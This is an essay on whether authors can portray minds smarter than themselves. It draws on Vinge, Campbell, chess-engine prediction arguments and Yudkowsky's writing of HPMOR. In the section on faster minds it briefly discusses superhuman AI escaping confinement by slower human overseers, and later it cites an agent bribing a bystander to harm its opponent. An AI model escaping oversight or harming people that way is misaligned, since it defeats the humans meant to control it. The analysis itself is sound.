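# Writing minds smarter than their author: can superintelligence be depicted?

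## Campbell's rejection letter and Vinge's claim

A superintelligence is a mind that far surpasses the best humans in nearly all kinds of thinking. Fiction writers have described such minds for more than a century, and people who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) now describe them too. Both groups have difficulty because they must supply the thoughts and actions of a mind far smarter than their own.

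The best-known statement of the difficulty comes from Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), an American science-fiction novelist who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University. Vinge traced it to a rejection letter from John W. Campbell, the editor of the magazine *Analog*. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later named it Vinge's Law and summarized it as the rule that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors. Vinge also came to think that the same limit applies to anyone who tries to describe the future, because minds greater than ours may soon be shaping it.

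### A chimpanzee with the government's files

Vinge wrote "Bookworm, Run!" in 1962, in his last year of high school, and *Analog* published it in March 1966. He recalls in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* that he set out to write about the first man with a direct link between mind and computer, with experiments on chimpanzees only as a lead-up. When he described the plot at length to his younger sister, she said it sounded pretty dull except for the part about the chimpanzee. So he wrote that part and planned to write "the important story", the one about a human, after the chimpanzee story had made him famous.

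The chimpanzee, Norman Simmons, has a brain in constant wireless contact with an optical computer hidden in a maze of military tunnels under Michigan. The scientists who built the system needed the US government's central archive to program the computer, and the connection accidentally stayed live afterwards. In six weeks Norman absorbs everything in the archive, about 10<sup>15</sup> bits. He learns that the penalty for unauthorised use of the most secret files is death, so he runs away. He recites the spoken passcodes that open the tunnel doors, takes off in a light aircraft, crashes it, and hitches a lift to Marquette with a drunken truck driver. There he works out that the Soviet spy network in the area is larger than American intelligence believes, and he offers himself to the spies in the hope of reaching Canada. Soldiers fire a gas that destroys people's power to resist suggestion,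 but Norman keeps some initiative because part of his mind is in the computer, miles away. When he gets more than about fifteen miles from it, the signal takes too long to travel. His thoughts break up into map references and digits, and the soldiers recover a terrified animal.

Pederson, the general in command of the tunnels, is appalled that in under six hours an experimental animal has escaped from the most secure post in America, eluded a large armed force and uncovered a spy ring. If the scientists do this to a man and choose the wrong one, Pederson argues, only a lucky accident could save everyone else, "for we can't outthink that which, by definition, is smarter than we." News then arrives that the Soviets have wired a dog to a computer and plan to do the same to one of their leaders, and the general concludes that the Americans will have to go ahead. The sequel was to be about the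 first amplified human.

Vinge kept Norman limited enough for a teenage author to depict. Norman has the emotional maturity of a nine-year-old and takes his plans from adventure stories. His advantage lies mostly in memory and speed. The project's mathematician guesses that he could get from algebra well into calculus with a couple of hours' study. Norman also conveniently overlooks things that a human hero with an adult's sense of the world would have no such excuse for missing. He has the Library of Congress in his head, yet he stands at the side of a highway with his thumb out, unaware that a talking chimpanzee is an unusual sight. Vinge evidently saw the problem, since he adds in a parenthesis that Norman has "an artificial block" against fully realising how unusual he is. Norman has also never asked himself how far he can travel from his computer, although he could have found out, and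 Pederson admits that with more time he probably would have.

### The letter

Vinge never wrote the important story. He reports that he once tried "something similar" and that Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

The evidence for this letter is Vinge's later account, in a note to "Bookworm, Run!" in his 1987 collection *True Names and Other Dangers*, which he reprinted in 2001. He quotes two sentences but gives no date and does not describe the story Campbell rejected. Still, his account is credible because Campbell had been telling other writers much the same thing since before Vinge was born.

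The critic Alexei Panshin, in *Man Beyond Man*, describes an earlier case. In about 1939 the writer A. E. van Vogt proposed *Slan*, a novel about a superior successor to humanity, told from the successor's point of view. Campbell replied that only a superman could write such a novel. Van Vogt wrote it anyway, by making his hero a hunted nine-year-old telepath who knows very little about his own kind. Campbell serialised the book in the autumn of 1940, and it was the most popular story his magazine ran that year. About twenty-five years later he wrote to the author E. E. Smith that van Vogt had "proved me 100% wrong."

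That puts Campbell's admission in the mid-1960s, within a few years of his telling Vinge that nobody could write a story of this sort. A third letter, to the writer Clifford Simak, partly reconciles the two. In it, Campbell explained that an author cannot *fully* portray a superman. But a superman has to grow up, and he is first below the level of a human adult and then equal to it. The author can show those stages and win the reader's trust in the character, which then carries over when the character passes beyond comprehension. Van Vogt had therefore proved Campbell wrong about the point of view, but had not made the adult superman any easier to portray.

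Panshin thinks Campbell misread the book. Panshin argues that van Vogt saw superiority as relative, and that the boy in *Slan* grows rapidly but makes no final leap beyond what readers can follow. If superiority comes in degrees, an author might be able to write a character who is a little superior, or superior in some respects, and "you can't write this story" is too blunt.

Vinge took a practical lesson from his rejection and listed ways to write about a superhuman character. A writer can keep the character offstage and show only its effects, its remains or other people's reports of it. The character can be a child, as in Wilmar Shiras's *Children of the Atom*, or in disguise, as in Campbell's story "The Idealists". It can also be senile, as in an episode of the television series *Quark* that Vinge enjoyed. Vinge remarks that Campbell never mentioned this last option, which suggests that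 the others came from Campbell.

The options overlap. In the Shiras story "In Hiding" (1948), which became part of *Children of the Atom*, an extremely intelligent boy protects himself by trying to behave like any other child, according to the SF Encyclopedia's summary. He is therefore both young and disguised. All the options spare the author from having to write down a full-strength superhuman thought, because the child has not yet had one, the senile character no longer has them, the disguised character is acting ordinary, and the offstage character is absent from the scene.

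### From one character to the whole future

Campbell's remark concerned a kind of story, and Vinge took one more, fairly natural step to reach a claim about the future. "Hard" science fiction, the kind Vinge liked to write, works by extrapolation: the writer takes known science and asks what people will build with it. If machines or amplified humans smarter than any of us do the building, the writer has to guess what a superhuman inventor would invent, which is the same job as writing the inventor's thoughts. Leaving the inventor out of the story does not help much, because the inventions still fill the setting. In a 2001 interview with the magazine *Locus*, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, Vinge explained that "the creative impetus would not be from us."

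Vinge told the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke in 2003 that he first used the word "singularity" for this in 1982, on a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. He first used it in print in January 1983, in a short opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*. In the central passage, reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he wrote that we would soon create intelligences greater than our own, and that history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. He also advised other writers that a story set more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between, so that the world stays intelligible.

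Vinge's note in *True Names and Other Dangers* connects this idea to his chimpanzee story, "Bookworm, Run!" He writes that he had tried a straightforward extrapolation of technology in the story and found himself "precipitated over an abyss." He uses "the Singularity" to mean the point after which minds greater than ours shape events and our extrapolations fail.

In *Technological Singularity*, an essay first given at a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) presented the writers' trouble as an early symptom of something that would happen to everybody. He wrote that hard science fiction writers had come to feel "an opaque wall across the future." They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years away, but now their most careful extrapolations put it in the near future. Even an empire spanning the planets of one solar system seemed like a project for beings other than humans. Vinge said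 he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge does not think fast change alone would produce the wall. In the same essay, he quotes the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's report that John von Neumann had spoken in the 1950s of technology approaching an "essential singularity". Vinge thinks von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. He believes that progress without superhuman minds would bring a glut of riches that people never properly absorbed, but that people could still describe it.

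One might object that the future has always been unpredictable. The SF Encyclopedia records the suggestion that earlier versions of our culture could not have predicted our own networked, data-filled life. Vinge replies by comparing people with animals. In the note to his story, he says that a bright fellow like Mark Twain could predict television, while a dog never could. In Lightspeed's *Vernor Vinge*, an interview from the early 2010s, he imagines bringing Twain into the twenty-first century. Twain would need a day or two of explanation and would then probably have a very good time, whereas no explanation of our world would mean anything to a goldfish.

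The version with the dog is about prediction, while the version with the goldfish is about understanding, even with a patient teacher. The difference matters a lot to a writer. If the only problem is prediction, an author can't supply the material, but readers could follow it if someone else did. If we couldn't understand a superintelligence even with its help, it couldn't write the story for us either.

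Vinge plainly means the stronger claim. In 2003 he told Blaschke that the world after the Singularity is "intrinsically unknowable" to people on our side of it. But his support for this is thin. He concedes in the 1993 essay that he has "only analogies to point to" for what follows the event. He also assumes the point in dispute when he uses them. A goldfish cannot follow an explanation of anything, but people regularly follow explanations of things they could never have worked out for themselves. The next step up may be like the one from goldfish to human, or it may be more like a longer version of the one from Twain to us.

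Vinge reports that a friend in robotics told him the new world will be intelligible to people whose own intelligence rises along with it. The friend intended to be one of them. Vinge accepts this exception, but it doesn't help a novelist writing today for readers with ordinary minds.

### Faster minds and better minds

Vinge distinguished two meanings of "smarter than human" while arguing about safety. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed that people could confine superhuman devices and examine their results safely. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked at home, with limited access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly. Given some years of your time, you would surely find a way out. Ten years of planning for you would be a little over five minutes for your masters.

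Vinge calls a humanlike mind that runs much faster "weakly superhuman". A strongly superhuman mind is better in kind, and speed alone would not produce one. To show the difference, he imagines a dog's mind running at very high speed and asks whether a thousand years of doggy living would add up to any human insight. He expects the answer to be no. He also complains that many speculations about superintelligence assume the weak kind, because he thinks the strong kind is a better guide to the world after the Singularity.

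Weak superhumanity is much easier to write, because a novelist can spend a month on a reply that the character gives in a second. Most of what Norman can do is of this type, which is a large part of why a high-school student could write him. If Vinge is right, extra months do not help with strong superhumanity, because the author is in the position of Vinge's dog. Vinge expected such minds to exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, and to copy and merge pieces of themselves. But he admits that it is hard to say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like, and he does not try to narrate it.

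### Thinking, deciding and results

Campbell's "you can't write this story" also combines three things a writer might try to depict: how a mind thinks, what it decides, and what results. "Bookworm, Run!" contains all three, and Vinge depicts some better than others.

The weakest part is the portrayal of how Norman thinks. Vinge prints the archive entries that flood into Norman's head, which are vivid but show retrieval, not reasoning. The story's one real feat of insight is the deduction about the Soviet spies, and Vinge presents it as a hunch. He gives a few clues about the men in charge in Moscow, then writes that many small details "seemed to crystallize into an idea" that Norman knew to be right "without any specific reason."

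Readers can judge Norman's decisions because they see him act on them. Some are good, such as erasing his computer's location from the archive before anyone comes looking. He also makes the mistake of offering himself to professional spies, and sees how naive the plan was within a minute of trying it. Decisions are especially risky for an author to write, because a reader who can think of a better move will stop believing in the character. They are also the subject of what Yudkowsky calls Vinge's Principle, the claim that you cannot predict exactly what an agent smarter than you will do.

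Results are the easiest of the three to supply, because an author can assert any result. Without decisions to account for it, the reader has only the author's word that intelligence was the cause. Pederson lists the escape, the evasion and the spy ring in a single sentence, and the list is impressive, though less so to a reader who remembers that somebody had left the key in the aircraft's ignition. Later attempts to portray a superior mind should be judged on each of the three separately, since a writer can succeed at one and fail at the others.

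## A chess opponent stronger than you: the argument stated and tested

Vinge's Law rests on a claim about prediction that Yudkowsky usually explains with chess. His example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match. Chess works well here because two players can find out which of them is better, and because the record of a game contains only decisions.

The argument appears in Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*. (Arbital is an online encyclopedia whose pages on AI are mostly Yudkowsky's work.) Step by step, it runs like this:

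1. Suppose you could say, in every position, which move Deep Blue would make.
2. Then you could sit down against any opponent and, whenever your turn came, make the move you expected from Deep Blue.
3. Your moves would be the same as Deep Blue's, so you would play as well as Deep Blue.
4. You do not play as well as Deep Blue.
5. So there are positions in which you cannot say what Deep Blue would do.

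The conclusion is weaker than it may look, because it allows you to predict most of Deep Blue's moves, so long as you miss enough of the ones that matter. For example, if you take its queen and it can take yours back, you know it will. Arbital also limits the argument to games too complicated for anyone to play perfectly, and to predictions made "without machine aid", since anybody can find out what a chess program will play by running a copy of it.

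In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy presents the same reasoning as a proof about superintelligence in general. He argues that anyone who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions and would therefore be just as smart, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. The proof works only if "accurately predict" covers all the decisions. Someone can predict that a superintelligence will not delete itself for no reason and still be less smart than it is. Yampolskiy accepts that people can predict its decisions better than by random guessing.

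In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tried the copying step on a machine. They had Stockfish, then the strongest chess engine, rate every legal move in every position from 10 million human games, and trained a neural network to predict those ratings. The network plays the legal move it predicts Stockfish would rate highest, without looking ahead.

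The network reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, against people in fast games on the website Lichess. In a tournament among programs, it was rated 2299, and the version of Stockfish it had learned from was rated 2711. Under the Elo system used for chess ratings, a gap of 400 points means that the stronger player should score about ten points for every one the weaker player scores. Copying therefore works much as the argument requires, because good predictions made the network a strong player but its remaining errors left it well behind the original.

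### Unsure of the moves, sure of the result

Deep Blue's programmers could not have told you its next move, but they knew it chose moves to win, so they could predict that it would steer the game towards positions that were good for it. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes this state of mind, in which you are unsure of a smarter agent's actions but confident of the outcome. As the other player gets stronger, you become less able to predict its next move and more certain that it will win.

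In an earlier essay, *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asks what it means to believe that Kasparov is better than some ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to predict different moves for the two, because for either he would guess the best move he could see. His belief still has content, because he expects their game to end in one of the vast number of positions where Kasparov wins. He compares this to being driven to the airport by a friend who lives in a city you do not know. You cannot predict each turn, but you know where you will end up.

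A commenter on the essay objected that a thermostat does the same thing. Nobody can say when the heating will come on next Tuesday, yet anybody can predict the temperature of the room. The commenter is right, since any system that corrects its course towards a goal shows this pattern, not only a superior mind. The prediction about the airport ride also depends on knowing beforehand that your friend wants you to catch the flight and can find the way. If you did not know what a superintelligence wanted, you could not predict the outcome as confidently.

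You might still recognise its work. In an Arbital example, people find a giant alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables. They can see that the pipes are good for holding a shape and the cables for carrying power, and infer a very capable designer, without any idea what the machine is for. Vinge's suggestion that a writer keep the superhuman character offstage and show only its remains depends on readers being able to make this kind of inference.

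### RandomBlue

You may also fail to predict a player because the player is bad. Yudkowsky separates the two cases by comparing Deep Blue with an imaginary program called RandomBlue.

Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down a probability for every legal move it could make. These probabilities can be well calibrated but uninformative. With 20 legal moves, you could give each one 5 per cent, and moves you gave 5 per cent would be played 5 per cent of the time. RandomBlue is an opponent that picks each move at random using your probabilities, so at every turn you have the same expectations about its move as about Deep Blue's. Yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and should be able to beat RandomBlue.

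Suppose you gave a 2 per cent chance to a move that seems to throw away a bishop, and Deep Blue plays it. Deep Blue plays whichever move it rates highest, so it must have rated this one above every alternative. It may have found a flaw in the move you thought best, but that alone would not explain the choice, because you also preferred many other moves to this one. Most likely, giving up the bishop is much stronger than you realised, and your prospects have got worse.

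Now suppose RandomBlue makes the same move. It picked the move at random, with the 2 per cent probability you had assigned, so your low opinion of the move stands and you win a bishop. If every turn carries a 2 per cent chance of such a blunder, the chance of at least one in 40 moves is 1 − 0.98<sup>40</sup>, or about 55 per cent. RandomBlue is a weaker player than you are, because you would always play the move you thought best and it does so only some of the time.

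Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, built something close to RandomBlue, although they were predicting amateurs. They trained networks on human games from Lichess, leaving out every player above a certain rating. Each network could then use the same predictions to choose moves in different ways, either drawing them at random from the probabilities it had learned or nearly always taking the most probable one. Networks trained only on players rated up to 1000, or up to 1300, played at about 1500 when they took the most probable move. When they drew at random, they did not play better than the people they had learned from.

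So your probabilities for single moves do not determine what result you should expect from the whole game. Arbital attributes this to your limited computing power, since you cannot follow every possible continuation to the end. Your belief about the result has to rest instead on what you know about how each player chooses its moves. A novelist has the same problem, because an unpredictable character is only another RandomBlue unless readers have some reason to think its strange move was a good choice.

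### A 1500 player against a 3600 engine

Some numbers show how far apart the two kinds of prediction can be. Let a club player rated 1500 face an engine rated 3600. In the Elo formula, as in the Irish Chess Union's *Basic Rating Formulae*, a win counts as 1 point and a draw as ½, and the weaker player's expected score is

e = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>D/400</sup>)

where D is the difference between the ratings. Here D is 2100, so 10<sup>D/400</sup> is about 178,000 and e is about 0.000006. The club player should expect one point in roughly 178,000 games. Anyone who predicts that the engine will win the next game will be right practically every time.

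If the same player tries to name the engine's moves, with an even chance of being right on each, the chance of naming 40 in a row is (½)<sup>40</sup>, or about one in a trillion. To have a 50 per cent chance of naming all 40, the player would need a 98.3 per cent chance of being right on each move.

The first figure, 0.000006, is an estimate from a formula, not a measurement. Engine ratings mostly come from engines playing one another. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, puts Stockfish 18 at 3829 for a variant of chess with rearranged starting positions, and no club players took part. The formula is also less reliable for lopsided games. In an analysis of real results in ChessBase's *The Elo rating system*, favourites exactly 400 points ahead scored 88.2 per cent over 836 games, where the formula gives 90.9. According to ChessBase's *Why FIDE dropped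 the 400 point rule*, the tables of the international chess federation, FIDE, already give the favourite 100 per cent at a gap of 750 points, well below the 2100 points in this comparison. But even if 0.000006 were too low by a factor of a thousand, the club player would still expect less than one point in a hundred games.

The even chance of guessing each move is also an assumption, and probably a generous one. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young et al., 2020) compared Stockfish's choices with the moves amateurs played on Lichess, and they matched only 33 to 41 per cent of the time. At 40 per cent a move, the chance of guessing all 40 moves correctly falls to about one in eight quadrillion. But some moves are obvious, such as taking back a piece. If 15 of the 40 were certain and the guesser had an even chance on each of the other 25, the chance would be about one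 in 34 million.

A player can play well without matching another player's exact moves, because a position may offer several strong ones. For this reason, *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) also counts how often a network's choice falls within Stockfish's top three, five or ten. A small version of Ruoss and colleagues' network picked Stockfish's first choice in only about 63 per cent of positions but solved 83 per cent of a set of chess puzzles. A writer who wants a convincing grandmaster needs strong moves, which are easier to find than the exact moves a particular grandmaster would play.

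### An air conditioner in the eleventh century

A beginner facing a chess engine cannot list everything it might do on the board. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain when we cannot hold all its possible strategies in our minds or say precisely what it can and cannot do there. The domain matters because the beginner can still be quite sure that the engine will not knock over the board. Superior intelligence is the classic cause, but Yudkowsky adds that a less capable agent could also be uncontainable if it searched among options that people find hard to think about.

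He calls an agent *strongly* uncontainable when it knows facts we lack and can use them to form plans that we would not recognise as good even if we saw them in advance. His example is a householder in the eleventh century who wants a cooler house. A plan to bring water from the river and run it over nearby surfaces would make sense to the householder, but a design for an air conditioner would not. The machine depends on the relation between the pressure of a gas and its temperature, which nobody knew at the time. Without an explanation or a working model, the householder could not tell that the design would solve the problem.

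Yudkowsky's example works only because he withholds the explanation, so it does not support Vinge's stronger belief that the world after the Singularity would be unintelligible to us even with a patient teacher. An eleventh-century craftsman with some physics lessons might do nearly as well as Mark Twain would in the twenty-first century.

The example does show that a storyteller of the time could have described a box that blows cold air, but could not have drawn the plans. If he had made up plans, though, his audience could not have told them from real ones. Strong uncontainability prevents an author from supplying the true details, but it also makes it hard for readers to catch false ones.

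The argument does not apply to very simple games. An adult who knows the basic strategy never loses at tic-tac-toe, so the best a superintelligence could do is draw. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* explains the exception with the idea of a rich problem, one where more computing power keeps producing better solutions. Tic-tac-toe is not rich, because people can explore all of it. A very hard problem can also fail to be rich if it has one right answer and no clues to where it lies. For example, a superintelligence guessing the combination of a perfectly made lock would have to try numbers, just as a person would.

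An author could write a superintelligence's play in such a case without a mistake, but only if the characters stay within the game. Yudkowsky points out that an agent that could send a message outside the game might offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent in the face.

### From the Principle to the Law

The wiki page *Vinge law* presents Vinge's Principle as the nonfictional form of the rule that authors can't write characters much smarter than themselves. It justifies the rule by saying that you would have to be as smart as such a character to know how they would think. This reasoning is too hasty, because an author has an easier job than someone who wants to play chess like Deep Blue.

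A player needs a reply to every position that might come up, because the opponent chooses half the moves. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, three moves by the opponent can lead to 30 × 30 × 30, or 27,000, different situations. An author who puts a game into a novel writes one line of play and chooses the moves for both sides. The author can start from a pretty checkmate and work backwards to the moves that lead the villain into it.

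The author also does not have to predict anything. A guess about what Deep Blue would play in a given position can be wrong, but an invented superintelligence has no actual move for the author to guess, so any sufficiently good move will do. Writers who offer their stories as forecasts, as some did in 2025, lose much of this freedom because they do not control what would happen in response in the real world.

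Checking a good move can also be easier than finding it. Few people could quickly find two smaller whole numbers that multiply to make 8,051, but anyone with a pencil can confirm that 83 × 97 does. An author can therefore gather ideas from experts, history and many failed attempts, and keep the one that survives checking. Pooling other people's ideas may help even when none of them is brilliant. Zhang and colleagues' network learned only from players rated 1000 or below and outplayed them all, because the players made different blunders and the move the network rated most probable tended not to be one of them. It still reached only about 1500, roughly average for Lichess. Checking fails when, as with the air conditioner, a plan's merit depends on facts that nobody knows. The author will then throw out the right answer along with the wrong ones.

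Authors also have more time than their characters, so a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. That is enough to depict weak superhumanity, and plotting tricks can stretch an author's abilities a little further. But according to *Vinge law*, the novelist Larry Niven still thought superhumanly intelligent characters were very hard to write.

A character built one clever decision at a time may also lack an overall plan. When Ruoss and colleagues' chess network is far ahead, it rates several moves as near-certain wins and can switch between them without carrying any plan through, so it sometimes fails to win from a winning position. A fictional genius could be just as aimless over 300 pages, even though each decision looked good when the author wrote it.

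So Vinge's Law does not follow from Vinge's Principle, but a narrower version of the Law has a shorter argument. A human wrote every decision on the page, so at least one human could think of it, given enough time and luck. Scholars Online's *The Sherlock Holmes Law* gives a rule of this kind: "A fictional character can think no thought that the author cannot." This is close to a truism, and it restricts authors less than it seems to. A character can have the author's best thoughts within seconds, in the middle of a fight, without knowing how the plot ends. The rule excludes only thoughts that the author could not have under any conditions, but strong superhumanity is supposed to consist of those thoughts.

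Even here, a novelist today can get around the problem by running a chess engine and copying its moves into the book, which Campbell's writers could not do. The moves on the page are then actually superhuman, although the novelist may be unable to explain them.

### Deep Blue with pencil and paper

Another objection, from a reader of Arbital's page, is that Deep Blue is a program, so a person with enough paper could do all its calculations by hand and predict its exact moves. The reader suspected the machine was merely faster than us and doubted it was "better" in any deeper sense.

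The objection holds in principle, but Deep Blue searched more than 100 million positions a second. A person checking one position a minute would need about 190 years to cover one second of its search.

But the argument would hold even if people lived that long. A person who worked out Deep Blue's move in every position could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves, and so would no longer be the weaker player. This is the connection between predicting and playing claimed in the argument. Vinge's Principle is about what two players can do with the time and equipment they actually have, so "without machine aid" has to exclude working through a machine's program on paper.

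The objection is stronger against Vinge's comparison between people and dogs. A person could in principle work out the decisions of any mind that runs as a program, without understanding them, by carrying out the program one line at a time, which a dog could not do however long it lived. This doesn't help a novelist, who has no superintelligence's program to work from. But it suggests that the gap between us and a superintelligence would differ in at least one important way from the gap between a dog and us.

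### What the argument rules out

The argument does not apply to results, which are what you can predict best once you know what a superior mind wants. Some people think we could predict a good deal even without knowing its particular aims. Yampolskiy quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and the physicist Michael Nielsen, who proposed using the laws of physics to exclude some futures.

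The argument implies that an author can't work out what a smarter mind would decide in every situation. It doesn't rule out depicting particular decisions that the author has chosen, worked on for months and set in a world arranged to suit them. This gets harder as a story gets longer, partly because readers, like chess opponents, start to raise possibilities the author may not have prepared for, such as why the character didn't just call the police.

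The argument is not directly about thinking. Ruoss and colleagues' network chooses many of the same moves as Stockfish without Stockfish's search, so very different processes can produce the same move. But a complete and correct account of how a mind reached its decisions would include the decisions, so an author who cannot supply them cannot write that account either. The author can still write thoughts that sound superior, and readers will have to judge them mostly by what the character then does.

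## Sherlock Holmes and Methods of Rationality: how an author can exceed himself a little

In Arthur Conan Doyle's *A Study in Scarlet* (1887), Sherlock Holmes meets Dr Watson and remarks at once, "You have been in Afghanistan, I perceive." In the next chapter he explains how he knew. Watson looked like a medical man but carried himself like a soldier, so he was an army doctor. His face was dark but his wrists were fair, so he had just come from the tropics. He was haggard, so he had suffered hardship and sickness, and he held his left arm stiffly, so he had injured it. Holmes concluded that the place in the tropics where an English army doctor could have suffered all this was clearly Afghanistan. He says the whole train of thought took him less than a second.

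The reasoning is not very good. Afghanistan is not in the tropics. An army doctor could have got his tan and his wound in southern Africa, where Britain had recently fought the Zulus, and a stiff arm could come from a fall off a horse rather than a wound. Even if each of the five inferences independently had a four-in-five chance of being right, all five would be right only about a third of the time (0.8<sup>5</sup>).

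Holmes is right anyway, because a passage like this is easy to write backwards. The author first decides that Watson is an army doctor just home from the Afghan war, then works out what such a man would look like and plants the signs. A few pages before the meeting, an old acquaintance tells Watson that he is "as thin as a lath and as brown as a nut." Holmes reasons in the opposite order, from Watson's appearance to the war. The author also has to make sure that no rival explanation is true, but this takes no effort, because Watson is invented and can't turn out to have been in Natal. Doyle describes Watson's war service at the start of the book, so readers know that Holmes is right before he explains why.

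According to Scholars Online, Holmes surpasses Doyle only in observing more minutely and drawing conclusions faster, and Doyle guarantees that the conclusions are correct. Doyle did less well with evidence he had not invented himself. The same essay mentions that he apparently believed in fairies because of some doctored photographs.

### Three ways to cheat

Yudkowsky set out the general method in his *Abridged Guide to Intelligent Characters*, a series of Tumblr posts recommended by katydee (2014). He lists three tricks. An author can use earlier chapters to introduce things that will help with a problem the character has to solve on the spot. The author can also choose only puzzles that the character is able to solve, so that the character seems able to handle whatever comes along. Finally, the author can declare that a very good-sounding idea works, although many such ideas fail in real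 life.

Yudkowsky used all three in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, his retelling of J. K. Rowling's stories with a Harry who has read a lot of science. He published it online in instalments between February 2010 and March 2015, and Fanlore's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* lists it at 122 chapters and 660,000 words. In 2025 he discussed with Gretta how he had written it, in the interview *HPMOR*.

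Planting took a lot of work. Yudkowsky wanted the authorities to arrest Harry's friend Hermione for an attack on another pupil, partly as a result of her own choices, but she was too sensible to get into that position. So he invented a society of girls who fight bullies, which was not in his outline, and wrote several chapters about it to bring her there. He also had to explain why clever children in danger would not tell a teacher, so he had Professor McGonagall, the obvious one to tell, instruct Harry early on that she did not want to hear anything against the professor who later proves to be the villain. Readers take the scene as a joke, but it rules out that option for the rest of the book.

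Yudkowsky also found that he could not make every idea work just by writing that it did. In his first plan for an escape from the wizards' prison, Harry built a rocket by magic, without help, and rode it out. Yudkowsky realised that Harry would certainly die. He told Gretta that readers would not have believed the plan if he had written that it worked, and that Harry would not have tried it anyway. Doyle can make Holmes's deduction about Afghanistan succeed because nobody can check it, but readers know enough about rockets to doubt that Harry would survive riding a home-made one.

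Complicated plots are also easier to write than they look, because the author already knows the answer. Harry owns a device that takes him back in time by up to six hours, and a reader once asked Yudkowsky what system of notes he used to keep the time-travel chapters consistent. He used none, because he "only had to hold one possibility" in mind and follow it forward, while readers had to consider several possible explanations until they saw the evidence.

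This sometimes had results Yudkowsky didn't foresee. Harry feels a sense of doom near his teacher, Professor Quirrell, and around the same point in the book he reflects that time-reversed matter would explode on touching ordinary matter. Some readers concluded that Quirrell was Harry himself, from the future. Yudkowsky had never thought of this, and he admits that it explains the clues. A detective like Holmes might well have reached the same conclusion from the same pages, and he would have been wrong only because the author had something else in mind.

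Yudkowsky thinks these artifices let an author break Vinge's Law slightly, by creating a character somewhat more intelligent than the work that went into it. But he adds, "You cannot get something for nothing." He blames Hollywood's unconvincing geniuses on lazy writers who try to depict genius without doing any thinking.

### Forty hours in three seconds

Suppose an author spends a 40-hour week solving a problem, then has a character reach the same solution in three seconds. The character thinks 48,000 times as fast as the author. That is an impressive case of weak superhumanity, but the solution is still one that an ordinary person found in a week.

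The author also can't keep this up for long. One hour of thinking at the same rate would take 48,000 hours of work, or 24 years at 2,000 hours a year. A fictional genius therefore has to be brilliant in short bursts, separated by long stretches in which little needs solving. Extra hours may also stop helping because, as Yudkowsky remarked to Gretta, someone who keeps thinking the same thoughts won't necessarily reach new ones. An author can spend more time but can't easily become smarter, which fits Niven's remark that superhuman characters are still very hard to write.

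A Scholars Online essay compares Holmes to an old home-computer processor running at 400 megahertz instead of 4. It would do everything a hundred times faster but could not do anything new. For contrast, the essay tells a possibly apocryphal story about the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss, who as a schoolboy had to add up the numbers from 1 to 100 as a punishment. He noticed that 1 and 100 make 101, as do 2 and 99, and so on through 50 pairs, and he gave the answer, 5,050, almost immediately.

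A teacher who heard only the answer could not tell Gauss from a boy who did 99 additions very quickly. The difference shows with bigger problems, because Gauss would still need only one multiplication, with longer numbers. At one addition a second, the other boy would take more than eleven days to add the numbers up to a million. If he were 48,000 times faster, he would finish in 21 seconds, but adding the numbers up to a billion would take him nearly six hours.

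Scholars Online concludes that an author must understand an idea like Gauss's before giving it to a character. But understanding it is much easier than discovering it. A novelist who would never have thought of pairing the numbers can read about the trick in five minutes and give it to a heroine, although readers may have heard of Gauss too. An author can therefore write a character who thinks better than the author does, up to the level of the best ideas that others have already had and explained.

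An author who shows a fast thinker's reasoning on the page may also leave out too much. Over breakfast, Harry concludes that the people of ancient Atlantis must have arranged for objects to rise in the air when a wizard says "Wingardium Leviosa". He then slumps over with his forehead on his hand. Yudkowsky meant readers to see that the theory had just collapsed, since the words sound like garbled Latin and can hardly be more than several hundred years old, while Atlantis is thousands of years older. Many readers, including Gretta, missed this. Yudkowsky says that if he could add one word to the book, it would be "Contradiction", straight after the spell.

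### The readers' final exam

Near the end of the book, Yudkowsky gave his readers a problem to solve. In chapter 113, Harry is naked in a graveyard at night, holding only his wand. He faces the dark wizard Voldemort, who is also Professor Quirrell, and 36 of Voldemort's armed followers. Yudkowsky gave readers 60 hours, until just after midnight Pacific time on 3 March 2015, to find a way for Harry to escape immediate death. If nobody did, they would get "a shorter and sadder ending."

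The conditions were that nobody would rescue Harry and that he could use only abilities he had already shown. He could not persuade Voldemort to become good. If he raised his wand, or spoke in anything but the language of snakes, in which it is impossible to lie, Voldemort's followers would fire. Yudkowsky also cited Vinge's Principle, writing that readers should get no better answer by asking what a perfectly rational Harry would do than by asking what they would do themselves. Harry could therefore think of anything that a reader could explain exactly, but a reader who proposed that he persuade Voldemort had to work out what he should say.

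Volunteers sorted 1,843 replies. They classified 22 of the first 88 as containing no solution and four as conceding defeat. Others had Harry dig a tunnel by magic, turn Voldemort's blood into botulinum toxin or offer his services as an adviser. Six proposed that he send a thin string through the air with a power he had discovered earlier in the book, which let him transform part of an object.

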